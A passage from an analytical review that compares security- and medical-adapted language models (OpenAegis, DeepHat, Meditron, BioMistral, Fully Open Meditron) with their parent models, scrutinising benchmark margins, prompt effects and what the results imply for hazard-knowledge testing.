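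The parent models differ too, and OpenAegis is about 50 times as large as the other two models, but size alone doesn't seem to explain the contrast. Mayoral-Vilches lists an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, from the same family as Foundation-Sec's parent, practiced on cryptography exercises and went from solving 35% of them within eight tries to solving 88%. Cyber-Zero gained 13.1 points on capture-the-flag exercises after training on records of simulated attempts. MiST's advantage in reinforcement learning also appeared on tasks with checkable answers.

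Large gains on task tests thus look fairly common when the training resembles the test, while small gains on offensive questions look common when the model trains on security text. The missing experiment would train copies of one parent model separately on tasks and on text, then give both copies both kinds of test. Until someone runs it, a small gain on a knowledge test is poor evidence that an adapted model has gained no practical ability.

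### DeepHat, a model sold for offensive work

DeepHat, formerly WhiteRabbitNeo, is advertised by its developers as "uncensored", but that label is little evidence of what the model knows. Mayoral-Vilches calls the series the reference line for uncensored offensive security. Earlier versions started from Llama 2, and the current 7-billion-parameter version started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. According to Suryanto and colleagues, the developers report fine-tuning on more than a million question-and-answer pairs, with no continued pretraining. The developers have released the model but not the data.

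DeepHat scored 85.07% on RedSage-Bench's 10,000 offensive-security questions, and Qwen3-8B scored 86.16%. The 1.09-point gap is just outside the unpaired margin of error of about 1 point, but many questions share a source document, which probably makes the true margin wider, so the two models are best treated as level. DeepHat also scored lower on questions about security tools, by 0.7 points for Kali tools and 2.0 points for command-line tools.

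Across the nine other security sets in the same evaluation, DeepHat averages 75.4% and Qwen3-8B averages 75.7%. The scores are this close only because DeepHat leads by 14.2 points on root-cause mapping. On the other eight sets, it trails by an average of 2.1 points. A lead on root-cause mapping seems to be a common result of almost any kind of security training.

DeepHat beats Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 4.2 points on the offensive questions. But Suryanto and colleagues did not test DeepHat's parent model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the lead could come from the parent, the fine-tuning or both. "Uncensored" describes DeepHat's willingness to answer, which these tests don't measure. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, has at least as much offensive knowledge.

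### What general open-weight models can do

OpenAegis should also be compared with general models, which improved quickly in the second half of 2026. Even in its own evaluation, the unadapted Kimi K2.7 scored 22.1 points higher than Qwen 3.5, more than three-quarters of the gain from OpenAegis's specialist training.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the same month the CyberFactory paper appeared. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a CyberGym score of 84.5% for the model, which is 26.4 points above OpenAegis. GLM-5.3 may have been tested under more generous conditions than one hour per task, so the size of that gap is uncertain. CyberGym may also overstate GLM-5.3's abilities, since SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

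Other evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 is strong. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it can build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but GLM-5.3 also achieved the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

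The most demanding tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared results on this range with those on 70 short tasks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the range it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls on a range because it lacks security skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. A high score on single flaws, like OpenAegis's, therefore may not predict how well a model carries out a whole attack.

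Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got further in the same month. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of the range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the range in one of ten attempts. It scored 32% on a test of exploit development, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but the test's 41 tasks are too few to establish an 8-point difference. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks.

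Open-weight models had improved again by December. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's newer model, whose weights were released in November, matches a closed Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither finished the institute's hardest range. Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, completed a better-defended range with no deliberately planted route in. But for someone choosing a model to download, the relevant comparison for a security-adapted model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, and OpenAegis's 28.5-point gain over Qwen 3.5 doesn't show whether it would outperform that model.

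## Meditron and BioMistral, and what their makers reported

Meditron (2023) and BioMistral (2024) are two early medical models made by continued pretraining. Their developers gave the parent and adapted models the same fine-tuning and tested them again, a comparison that most security teams skipped. Apart from one reading test, continued pretraining mostly changed scores by a few points, and it brought no clear gain in virology or genetics. Newer general models have since overtaken both medical models, and the group behind Meditron has moved to fine-tuning alone.

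### Meditron's 48 billion tokens

In *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, based mainly at the Swiss university EPFL, continued the pretraining of the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They collected 48.1 billion tokens, trained on 46.7 billion and held back the rest to monitor progress.

| Source | Documents | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full medical papers | 4.9 million | 40.7 billion |
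| Abstracts of papers with no open full text | 15.7 million | 5.48 billion |
| General text, as replay | 494,000 | 420 million |
| Clinical guidelines | 41,000 | 107 million |

The papers and abstracts come from PubMed and PubMed Central, two public collections of biomedical literature. Guidelines, which tell clinicians how to diagnose and treat a condition, make up only 0.2% of the corpus, although the team considered them its best-supported text.

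### Meditron against Llama 2

The team used four sets of questions. MedQA comes from the US medical licensing exam and has versions with four and five answer options. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. In PubMedQA, the model reads a research abstract and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. The last set combines nine medical and biological subjects from MMLU.

They first tested the models with a few worked examples in the prompt. Then they fine-tuned both the parent and the adapted model on each test's practice questions and tested them again. MMLU has no practice questions, so for that test they used the models fine-tuned on MedMCQA. Each cell gives Llama 2's score, Meditron's score and the change in points.

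| Test | Questions | 7B, worked examples | 7B, fine-tuned | 70B, worked examples | 70B, fine-tuned | Largest 95% margin, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 500 | 49.1 → 69.3 (+20.2) | 61.8 → 74.4 (+12.6) | 72.8 → 79.8 (+7.0) | 78.0 → 80.0 (+2.0) | ±6.0 |
| MedQA, four options | 1,273 | 35.4 → 37.4 (+2.0) | 49.6 → 52.0 (+2.4) | 58.4 → 59.8 (+1.4) | 61.3 → 65.4 (+4.1) | ±3.9 |
| MedQA, five options | 1,273 | 29.1 → 28.7 (−0.4) | 44.0 → 47.9 (+3.9) | 49.0 → 52.0 (+3.0) | 59.2 → 60.7 (+1.5) | ±3.9 |
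| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 37.9 → 36.3 (−1.6) | 54.4 → 59.2 (+4.8) | 52.4 → 53.3 (+0.9) | 62.7 → 65.1 (+2.4) | ±2.1 |
| MMLU, nine subjects | 1,862 | 41.4 → 42.3 (+0.9) | 56.3 → 55.6 (−0.7) | 71.3 → 71.5 (+0.2) | 74.7 → 73.6 (−1.1) | ±3.2 |

With worked examples in the prompt, the 7B model's average rose by 4.2 points and the 70B model's by 2.5. Without PubMedQA, those gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.4 points. PubMedQA questions include the abstract, so they test reading more than recall. Llama 2 7B's PubMedQA score also depended heavily on the choice of worked examples, and the paper reports it as 49.1%, plus or minus 51.1 points.

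Neither model had a clear lead on MedMCQA before fine-tuning, but afterward Meditron led by more than the margin at both sizes. The medical text may have helped Meditron learn more from the practice questions, much as MiST learned more than Qwen from further training on code. Meditron gained nothing on MMLU, which had no practice questions of its own.

In trial runs with the 7B model, the PubMedQA gain came from adding abstracts and guidelines to the full papers and replay. This raised PubMedQA by 11.2 points and the fine-tuned average from 56.2% to 58.9%, while the other three tests changed by between −2.2 and +1.1 points. Repeating the papers that scored highest on quality criteria set by doctors barely changed the average (54.7% against 54.6%). As with RedSage, text that resembled the test helped more than text chosen for quality. Some of the PubMedQA gain could also be memorisation, because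 the questions come from PubMed abstracts. Hernández Cano and colleagues searched one fine-tuning set for copies of MedQA questions but mention no similar search of the pretraining corpus.

The gains on the other tests also appeared late. After 31 billion tokens, the 70B model scored slightly lower than Llama 2 on every test except PubMedQA.

### The 70.2% headline

Meditron's best-known result is 70.2% on four-option MedQA. It combines continued pretraining, fine-tuning and a voting method in which the model writes out five reasoned answers and the evaluator takes the most common one. Llama 2 70B scores 58.4% with worked examples alone and 63.8% with the same fine-tuning and voting, so

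$$70.2 - 58.4 = (63.8 - 58.4) + (70.2 - 63.8) = 5.4 + 6.4$$

Continued pretraining accounts for 6.4 of the 11.8 points, well outside the margin of about 3.6. But this is the most favourable comparison available. On the same questions, Meditron's lead is 4.1 points when the fine-tuned models answer directly and 1.4 points before fine-tuning. Averaged over all five columns of results, with fine-tuning and voting, the lead is 2.8 points.

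The paper's abstract also reports a 6-point lead over the best public model of similar size. The medical models in that comparison were trained differently, so the lead doesn't measure the effect of the corpus.

### BioMistral against Mistral 7B Instruct

In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) used about a sixteenth as much text, 3 billion tokens from 1.47 million PubMed Central articles. Their parent model was Mistral 7B Instruct, which Mistral had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They too tested the parent and adapted models, first with worked examples and then after fine-tuning both in the same way.

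| Test | Questions | Worked examples | Fine-tuned | Largest 95% margin, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 265 | 57.0 → 60.9 (+3.9) | 62.9 → 59.9 (−3.0) | ±8.4 |
| MMLU, medical genetics | 100 | 56.7 → 61.7 (+5.0) | 57.0 → 64.0 (+7.0) | ±13.6 |
| MMLU, anatomy | 135 | 46.9 → 49.6 (+2.7) | 55.6 → 56.5 (+0.9) | ±11.9 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 272 | 51.0 → 55.1 (+4.1) | 59.4 → 60.4 (+1.0) | ±8.4 |
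| MMLU, college biology | 144 | 58.6 → 56.9 (−1.7) | 62.5 → 59.0 (−3.5) | ±11.4 |
| MMLU, college medicine | 173 | 50.1 → 55.5 (+5.4) | 57.2 → 54.7 (−2.5) | ±10.5 |
| MedQA, four options | 1,273 | 42.3 → 44.4 (+2.1) | 42.0 → 50.6 (+8.6) | ±3.9 |
| MedQA, five options | 1,273 | 34.5 → 37.4 (+2.9) | 40.9 → 42.8 (+1.9) | ±3.8 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 72.2 → 37.6 (−34.6) | 75.7 → 77.5 (+1.8) | ±5.8 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 42.8 → 43.9 (+1.1) | 46.1 → 48.1 (+2.0) | ±2.1 |
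| Average of the ten | | 51.2 → 50.3 (−0.9) | 55.9 → 57.3 (+1.4) | |

Only two of the twenty changes exceed their margins, and neither is good evidence about medical knowledge. Labrak and colleagues attribute the 34.6-point fall on PubMedQA to the test's uneven mix of yes, no and maybe answers. Their compression experiments support this explanation, since storing BioMistral's parameters at lower precision raised its PubMedQA score to 61.7% with one method and lowered it to 22.4% with another. Compression can't add medical knowledge, so the score must depend heavily on which of the three answers the model tends to choose.

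The 8.6-point gain on four-option MedQA is also doubtful, because the parent's fine-tuned score of 42.0% looks too low. Fine-tuning lowered the parent's score slightly on this version but raised it by 6.4 points on the five-option version, which uses the same questions and should be harder. On the five-option version, BioMistral gained only 1.9 points.

The six MMLU subjects have 1,089 questions in total. BioMistral led on them by 3.4 points with worked examples and trailed by 0.6 after fine-tuning. Both differences are within the margin of error of about 4.2 points. When the team had the questions translated into seven other languages, BioMistral and its parent scored about the same. Poor translation may have hidden a difference, but a gain only in English could also mean that the model had become more used to English medical phrasing.

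Labrak and colleagues got their best results by merging BioMistral's parameters with those of its parent, Mistral 7B Instruct. After fine-tuning, the best of three merged versions averaged 59.4%, 3.5 points above the parent.

Labrak and colleagues also tested Meditron 7B, and the choice of base model mattered far more than the added medical text. Mistral 7B Instruct, with no added medical training, averaged 55.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 42.7% for Meditron. Hernández Cano and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking, but they fine-tuned Meditron on the tests' practice questions and did not fine-tune Mistral. They measured Mistral at 17.8% on PubMedQA, while Labrak and colleagues measured 72.2%. That 54-point gap, for what appears to be the same model, is larger than any gain either team reported.

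### Virology and genetics

Of the subjects these teams tested, virology and genetics are closest to hazard-relevant biology, though Labrak and colleagues did not test virology. All the Meditron scores below come from models fine-tuned on MedMCQA.

| Comparison with the parent | Virology | Medical genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B, direct answer | 41.2 → 38.2 (−3.0) | 71.8 → 64.6 (−7.2) |
| Meditron 70B, direct answer | 57.0 → 50.0 (−7.0) | 77.8 → 77.8 (0.0) |
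| Meditron 70B, written reasoning | 55.5 → 57.0 (+1.5) | 79.8 → 77.8 (−2.0) |
| Meditron 70B, vote of five answers | 53.9 → 56.4 (+2.5) | 81.1 → 85.9 (+4.8) |
| BioMistral, worked examples | not tested | 56.7 → 61.7 (+5.0) |
| BioMistral, fine-tuned | not tested | 57.0 → 64.0 (+7.0) |

The published percentages are consistent with a virology set of about 165 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. The genetics set has about 100 questions and a margin of 10 to 14 points. No change in the table exceeds its margin, and some of Meditron's scores rose while others fell. BioMistral's genetics scores rose in both rows, but the rows use the same questions, so they don't confirm each other independently.

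Virology is also the lowest-scoring of the nine MMLU subjects for every model in the Meditron paper. Reasoning and voting raised Llama 2 70B's score in the other eight subjects but lowered it in virology. This difference could be chance, but faulty or ambiguous questions would also produce it.

Even a large gain on medical exams would be little evidence that a model had learned more about weapons. Exam questions test what a student or doctor should know, such as which microbe causes a patient's symptoms or why the sickle-cell gene is common in some populations. WMDP instead started from the steps an attacker would take. A model could learn much more about diagnosing and preventing viral disease without learning anything that WMDP was built to detect.

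The flat virology scores aren't strong reassurance either. Meditron's corpus contains nearly 5 million full research papers, and much of their content is too specialised for an exam, so these questions wouldn't show whether the model had learned it. Neither team used WMDP, which came out only in March 2024, so their own results don't show whether the training raised hazard-relevant knowledge.

### Fully Open Meditron

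The Meditron group soon began to rely on fine-tuning. Meta reported that the group fine-tuned the 8B version of Llama 3 within 24 hours of getting it. A later generation, Meditron-3, was based on Llama 3.1. In May 2026 the group, now EPFL's LiGHT laboratory, released Fully Open Meditron. A model is "fully open" if its developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The group applied the same fine-tuning to five fully open general models, including the Swiss model Apertus, and to Google's Gemma 3 27B for comparison.

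The model card for EPFLiGHT's *Apertus-70B-MeditronFO* lists 601,000 training examples totalling about 150 million tokens, roughly 1/320 of the original Meditron corpus. The examples include existing medical exam questions, new questions and patient cases that a language model wrote, and questions based on clinical guidelines. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers. The first Meditron was trained on guidelines as documents rather than as question-and-answer pairs.

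The project page *Fully Open Meditron* (LiGHT Lab, EPFL, 2026) gives an average of 47.2% for Apertus 70B and 53.8% for its medical version. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, replaced these figures with 48.4% and 54.6%.

| Test | Apertus 70B, May 2026 | Apertus 70B, revised |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 52.4 → 56.3 (+3.9) | 52.8 → 60.2 (+7.4) |
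| MedQA | 60.6 → 68.6 (+7.9) | 61.9 → 71.1 (+9.2) |
| PubMedQA | 66.8 → 75.2 (+8.4) | 74.7 → 74.9 (+0.2) |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 12.3 → 16.9 (+4.6) | 13.0 → 17.3 (+4.3) |
| HealthBench, written answers | 43.7 → 51.9 (+8.1) | 39.4 → 49.3 (+10.0) |
| Average | 47.2 → 53.8 (+6.6) | 48.4 → 54.6 (+6.2) |

The revised results still show an average gain, but no gain on PubMedQA. The results for the smaller Apertus 8B changed even more. In the May results, its medical version scored 75.6% on PubMedQA, compared with 37.6% for the parent model. In the revised results, the parent scores 74.3% and the medical version scores 2.9 points lower.

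The first version, released in May, may have been trained on some test questions, although its developers reported screening for them. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe removing 4,197 examples that overlapped with test questions, including 1,000 from PubMedQA and almost 2,900 from MedMCQA. Before the removal, their corpus had 600,361 examples, almost exactly the number on the first version's model card.

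Much of the remaining gain on multiple-choice tests seems to come from practice with exam questions. When the team removed the existing exam questions from the 70B model's training data, its average on the four multiple-choice tests fell by 3.4 points. Removing the guideline questions lowered it by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Neither version of the project gives separate results for virology or genetics.

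### Gemma 3 and MedGemma

MedGemma 27B is Google's medical version of Gemma 3, which is also the base for one of the EPFL models. EPFL's team tested all three models. HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, and a language model grades each answer against criteria written by physicians.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | EPFL's medical version | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four multiple-choice tests, revised | 58.7% | 59.3% | 66.0% |
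| HealthBench, May 2026 | 57.5% | 58.0% | 55.9% |
| HealthBench, revised | 55.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
| HealthBench, revised and adjusted for length | 47.3% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The May announcement emphasised that EPFL's version scored 58.0% against MedGemma's 55.9%. But EPFL's version also writes longer answers, which have more chances to meet the physicians' criteria. After a standard adjustment for length, it scores 2.2 points below MedGemma and 1.4 below the model it was built from. The two sets of HealthBench scores also come from different grading models, and the choice of grader can change a score greatly. gpt-oss-120b's answers score 59.9% with one grader and 69.3% with another.

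MedGemma scored 7.3 points higher than Gemma 3 on the multiple-choice tests, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.2, but 0.6 points lower on HealthBench before the length adjustment. Google has not disclosed MedGemma's training corpus or full training method, so outsiders can't tell whether medical text, practice questions or something else produced the multiple-choice gain.

### Why the group dropped continued pretraining

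Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues don't give a reason. The first version of their paper, *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), describes continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning as the typical way to build a medical model. It also cites independent research in which biomedical models often failed to beat the general models they were built from when tested on unseen medical questions. They use that result to argue for better training data and tests, not against continued pretraining itself.

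A likely reason is that fine-tuning takes less computing time. Fine-tuning Apertus 70B took about three hours on 64 processors. At the speed that Hernández Cano and colleagues reported, one pass through the Meditron corpus would have taken about 13 days on 128 older processors. *Trade-offs in Medical LLM Adaptation* (2026) compares continued pretraining, fine-tuning and the two combined on French medical questions, and also recommends fine-tuning as the cost-effective default. Continued pretraining did increase the word overlap between written answers and reference answers, but a model can increase that overlap by adopting the field's phrasing without knowing more medicine.

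## Retests of medical models against their parents

Researchers outside the Meditron and BioMistral teams have retested both models, and many of the reported gains disappeared. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their exact parents. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten models and added questions about clinicians' notes on patients. The medical models mostly tied with their parents or lost to them. After fine-tuning on practice questions, they led by an average of 1.6 percentage points on medical knowledge and showed no reliable lead on clinical notes.

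The parent models had probably already trained on much of the same medical literature, which would explain the small gains. Three studies from 2026 report larger gains in some settings, mainly on German medical questions and unfamiliar biology problems. None of this work used WMDP or another hazard test, so it provides only indirect evidence about hazard-relevant knowledge.

### How the retest worked

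Jeong and colleagues used 13 sets of medical knowledge questions, drawn from the same four sources that Meditron's developers used, and eight sets based on clinical notes. These add up to 21, but their paper gives the total as 22. The questions based on notes ask, for example, whether a patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for.

The researchers who retested the medical models compared each one only with its own parent. They reported that the developers of three of the seven model releases they covered had not published that comparison, and that no developer had checked whether a difference could be due to chance.

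The team also chose prompts separately for each model. For every set of questions, they generated 10 prompt formats, which differed in details such as punctuation and capital letters, and added a standard one. They combined these 11 formats with 10 different selections of three worked examples, then gave each model whichever of the 110 prompts scored highest on a separate set of validation questions. For models with a format recommended by their developers, such as BioMistral, the team kept that format and chose only the examples. The selection is unreliable for the nine MMLU subjects, which have between 11 and 33 validation questions each. With 11 questions there are only 12 possible scores, so many of the 110 prompts must tie.

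To decide wins and ties, Jeong and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates the role of chance by resampling the test. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the medical model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $b_i$ be the same for its parent. The difference in accuracy over $n$ questions is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)$$

The team drew $n$ questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculated $\Delta$ for that draw. The comparison is paired because both models answer the same questions in each draw. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The medical model wins if the whole interval lies above zero, loses if it all lies below zero, and ties otherwise.

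Two models can tie even when one knows more than the other. The MMLU subjects have between 100 and 310 test questions each. For two models near 50% accuracy with a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, this gives a paired margin of error of about 6 to 10 points, so a real gain of 3 points would usually count as a tie. The team also did not correct for running many tests. Among the 89 comparisons on medical knowledge, chance alone would produce about two false wins and two false losses.

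### Results before fine-tuning

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on clinical notes, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. These percentages come from only 30 comparisons, because the notes in five of the eight sets were too long to leave room for examples. On medical knowledge, the models won 12.4%, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%.

The table gives wins, ties and losses against the parent, converted from the published percentages. The last row covers all the medical models, including the three named.

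| Model | Knowledge, no examples | Knowledge, three examples | Notes, no examples | Notes, three examples | Knowledge, fine-tuned | Notes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B | 0 / 9 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| Meditron 70B | 0 / 8 / 5 | 0 / 9 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 8 / 0 |
| BioMistral 7B | 4 / 9 / 0 | 6 / 7 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 8 / 0 |
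| All medical models | 8 / 50 / 31 | 11 / 44 / 34 | 21 / 27 / 27 | 8 / 5 / 17 | 14 / 12 / 0 | 5 / 68 / 2 |

Before fine-tuning, neither Meditron model beat its parent on any of the 13 knowledge sets, including PubMedQA, where Meditron's developers had reported a 20.2-point gain for the 7B model. BioMistral was the only model that won more often than it lost on knowledge questions both with and without examples. It never lost on those questions, so the 34.6-point fall on PubMedQA that its developers measured did not reappear either. Both large changes probably came from the prompts. Jeong and colleagues point out that BioMistral and its parent both score fairly low.

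Many of the losses may reflect poor formatting more than missing knowledge. The main scoring rule required a model's written answer to match the correct option, and an answer that named two options counted as wrong. When the team instead took the most probable answer letter, the medical models went from 11 wins and 34 losses to 10 wins and 13 losses on knowledge questions with three examples. The other 66 comparisons were ties. Meditron 70B, tested without examples, went from no wins and five losses to four wins and three losses. WMDP also scores models by answer letter, so these results are the better guide to how such models would score on a hazard test.

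Formatting can favour a medical model too. Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel beat their base model, Llama 2 70B, in 13 of 16 comparisons on clinical notes when the prompt contained no examples. Their training data included question-and-answer sets or conversations, whereas Llama 2 70B had no training in following instructions and may not have answered properly. When the prompt contained three examples, Clinical-Camel lost two of three comparisons, although Med42-v1 still won two of three.

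In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) asked models whether the abstracts of clinical trials gave the details that reporting standards require. The medical models BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM all scored lower than their general counterparts. The task tests reading more than medical knowledge, because the answers are in the abstract. Meditron and BioMistral did worse even though they had trained on research papers. Laï-king and Paroubek give no margins of error for these differences.

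### How a shared prompt produced gains

Jeong and colleagues repeated their comparison the way many developers test a new model, by choosing the best prompt for the medical model and giving the same prompt to its parent. On 11 knowledge sets, with three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel had no wins and four losses when each model used its own prompt. It had six wins and no losses when both used Clinical-Camel's prompt. Both counts include only statistically significant differences.

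The prompts can differ in ways that look trivial. For the clinical knowledge questions, the prompts chosen for Clinical-Camel and Llama 2 70B had identical instructions. Apart from the worked examples, they differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

Across all the medical models, when prompts contained no worked examples, using a shared prompt and dropping the significance test raised the models' share of wins over their parents from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes. Part of each increase comes from dropping the test, because without it every tie becomes a win or a loss. The Clinical-Camel result is therefore clearer evidence of the effect of prompts.

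The Meditron and BioMistral papers partly addressed this problem by trying different worked examples, but neither tried different formats. The problem also exists in hazard testing, where an evaluator who tunes a prompt on an adapted model and reuses it for the parent could mistake the prompt's effect for a rise in hazardous knowledge.

### After fine-tuning on each task

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned each medical model and its parent on the practice questions for each task. To save computing time, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results.

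The medical models now won 14 of 26 comparisons with their parents on medical knowledge and lost none. The average gain was only 1.6 points, but three of the four sets have between 1,273 and 4,183 questions, enough to detect fairly small differences. On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons were ties.

Several of the ten models trained largely on medical questions and conversations, so the group is not a pure test of continued pretraining. The two Meditron models, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM trained mainly on research papers. After fine-tuning, these four won 11 of 16 comparisons on medical knowledge. The papers therefore seem to have taught them something, which became visible once they were fine-tuned to answer questions. Meditron's developers also found clearer gains after fine-tuning on some tests.

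Still, 1.6 points is small next to the 13-point lead that Mistral 7B Instruct had over Meditron 7B when BioMistral's developers fine-tuned both.

### What the parents had already learned

Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may already have strong medical knowledge. Nearly all the medical models they tested used PubMed as their main source, and common pretraining datasets, such as the Pile and S2ORC, often include PubMed data. If a parent model has already trained on most of a corpus, continued pretraining on it mainly repeats the same text.

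Newer general models have usually trained on more text, so they should have less left to learn from medical text. The fine-tuning results offer some support for this. The two OpenBioLLM models, whose parents are versions of Llama 3, beat their parents in three of eight knowledge comparisons. Meditron and BioMedGPT-LM, whose parents are versions of the older Llama 2, beat theirs in nine of 12. However, OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed its training data, and a weaker medical corpus would produce the same pattern. The makers of Llama and Mistral have not published their full pretraining corpora either, so nobody outside those companies can directly check how much they overlap with the medical text.

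A proper test would need two versions of one parent that differ only in whether their pretraining data included medical literature. Both would then get the same continued pretraining. If prior exposure explains the small gains, the version without medical literature should gain much more than the other and end up at about the same level. O'Brien and colleagues' models with filtered biology data show that developers can build such parents. A cheaper test would compare medical papers from before and after the parent's training cut-off, with matching questions about each group.

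A model can get much better at predicting medical text without getting better at medical exams, so tracking its training loss would not be enough to measure exam performance. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with 0.1 billion parameters, on a general collection of 29.5 billion tokens, then continued training it on passages from the same collection that resembled medical exam questions. Perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for a next-token loss of $L$, fell from 27.3 early in this second stage to 13.6 at the end, but scores on MedQA and MedMCQA stayed near the level of guessing.

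This is only weak evidence for prior exposure. A model that small may lack the capacity to store the facts, whether or not they appeared in its earlier training data. The corpus may also not be very medical. Rahman and colleagues merged three selections of a million passages each from a pool of two million and report a total of three million, so many passages must appear more than once.

### German medical text

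General models have probably trained on less medical text in German than in English, so German medical text gives a rough test of the explanation. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap...?* (April 2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues filtered 7.3 million medical documents out of a German web crawl and used them to continue pretraining three general models that could already follow instructions.

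As a control, the team also trained one of the parent models on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, in which less than 1% of documents were medical. The scores are averages over four sets of German medical questions, and the margins come from the team's published standard errors.

| Parent | Added text | Parent's score | Adapted model | Change, points | 95% margin, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
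| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | German medical | 49.7% | 56.3% | +6.6 | ±4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | German medical | 59.1% | 64.9% | +5.8 | ±4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Random German | 59.1% | 61.7% | +2.6 | ±4.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B Instruct | German medical | 71.9% | 73.5% | +1.6 | ±4.3 |

The two 7B models gained more than the margin, which disagrees with the ties and losses that Jeong and colleagues found for most models before fine-tuning. The control explains part of the difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain splits as

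$$64.9 - 59.1 = (61.7 - 59.1) + (64.9 - 61.7) = 2.6 + 3.2$$

so nearly half of it could come from more practice with German. Doll and colleagues describe the medical version as clearly better than the control, but 3.2 points is within the unpaired margin of about 4.5 and right at the edge of a paired margin with a correlation of 0.5. On the German version of MedQA, the model trained on random text scored 0.6 points higher than the medical one. The adapted models also improved on German tests outside medicine, which again suggests that they learned more than medicine.

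The team gave every model one worked example and did not search for each model's best prompt, so some of the disagreement with Jeong and colleagues could come from prompting. Still, the prior-exposure explanation predicts both the gains on German text and the smaller gain for the 24B model, which started with more knowledge.

The study's main question was whether a specialised small model could catch up with a larger general one. The team merged the adapted Qwen model's parameters with its parent's, and the merged model averaged 65.3%, which narrowed the gap to the unadapted 24B model from 12.9 points to 6.7. A language model judging written answers preferred the small model's to the 24B model's in 31% of comparisons, up from 9% before adaptation. The same procedure made the 24B model worse, and the judge preferred its unadapted parent.

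These judgements are a doubtful measure of medical knowledge. The judge also preferred the merged Mistral 7B model to its parent, although a separate check found that 207 of the merged model's 216 answers mixed languages unexpectedly, compared with 12 for the parent.

BioMistral, which was trained mainly on English papers, averaged 43.6% on the German questions. That is 6.2 points below Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, a later version of its parent model that had no added medical training.

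### Sounding medical before knowing more

The same group later measured knowledge and writing separately. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues adapted eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 9.5 billion tokens of the German medical text. They saved 18 versions of each model during training and merged each version with its parent before testing. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and writing by having a language model compare the written answers with the parent's.

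To find out how quickly each score levelled off, the team fitted a curve to it:

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

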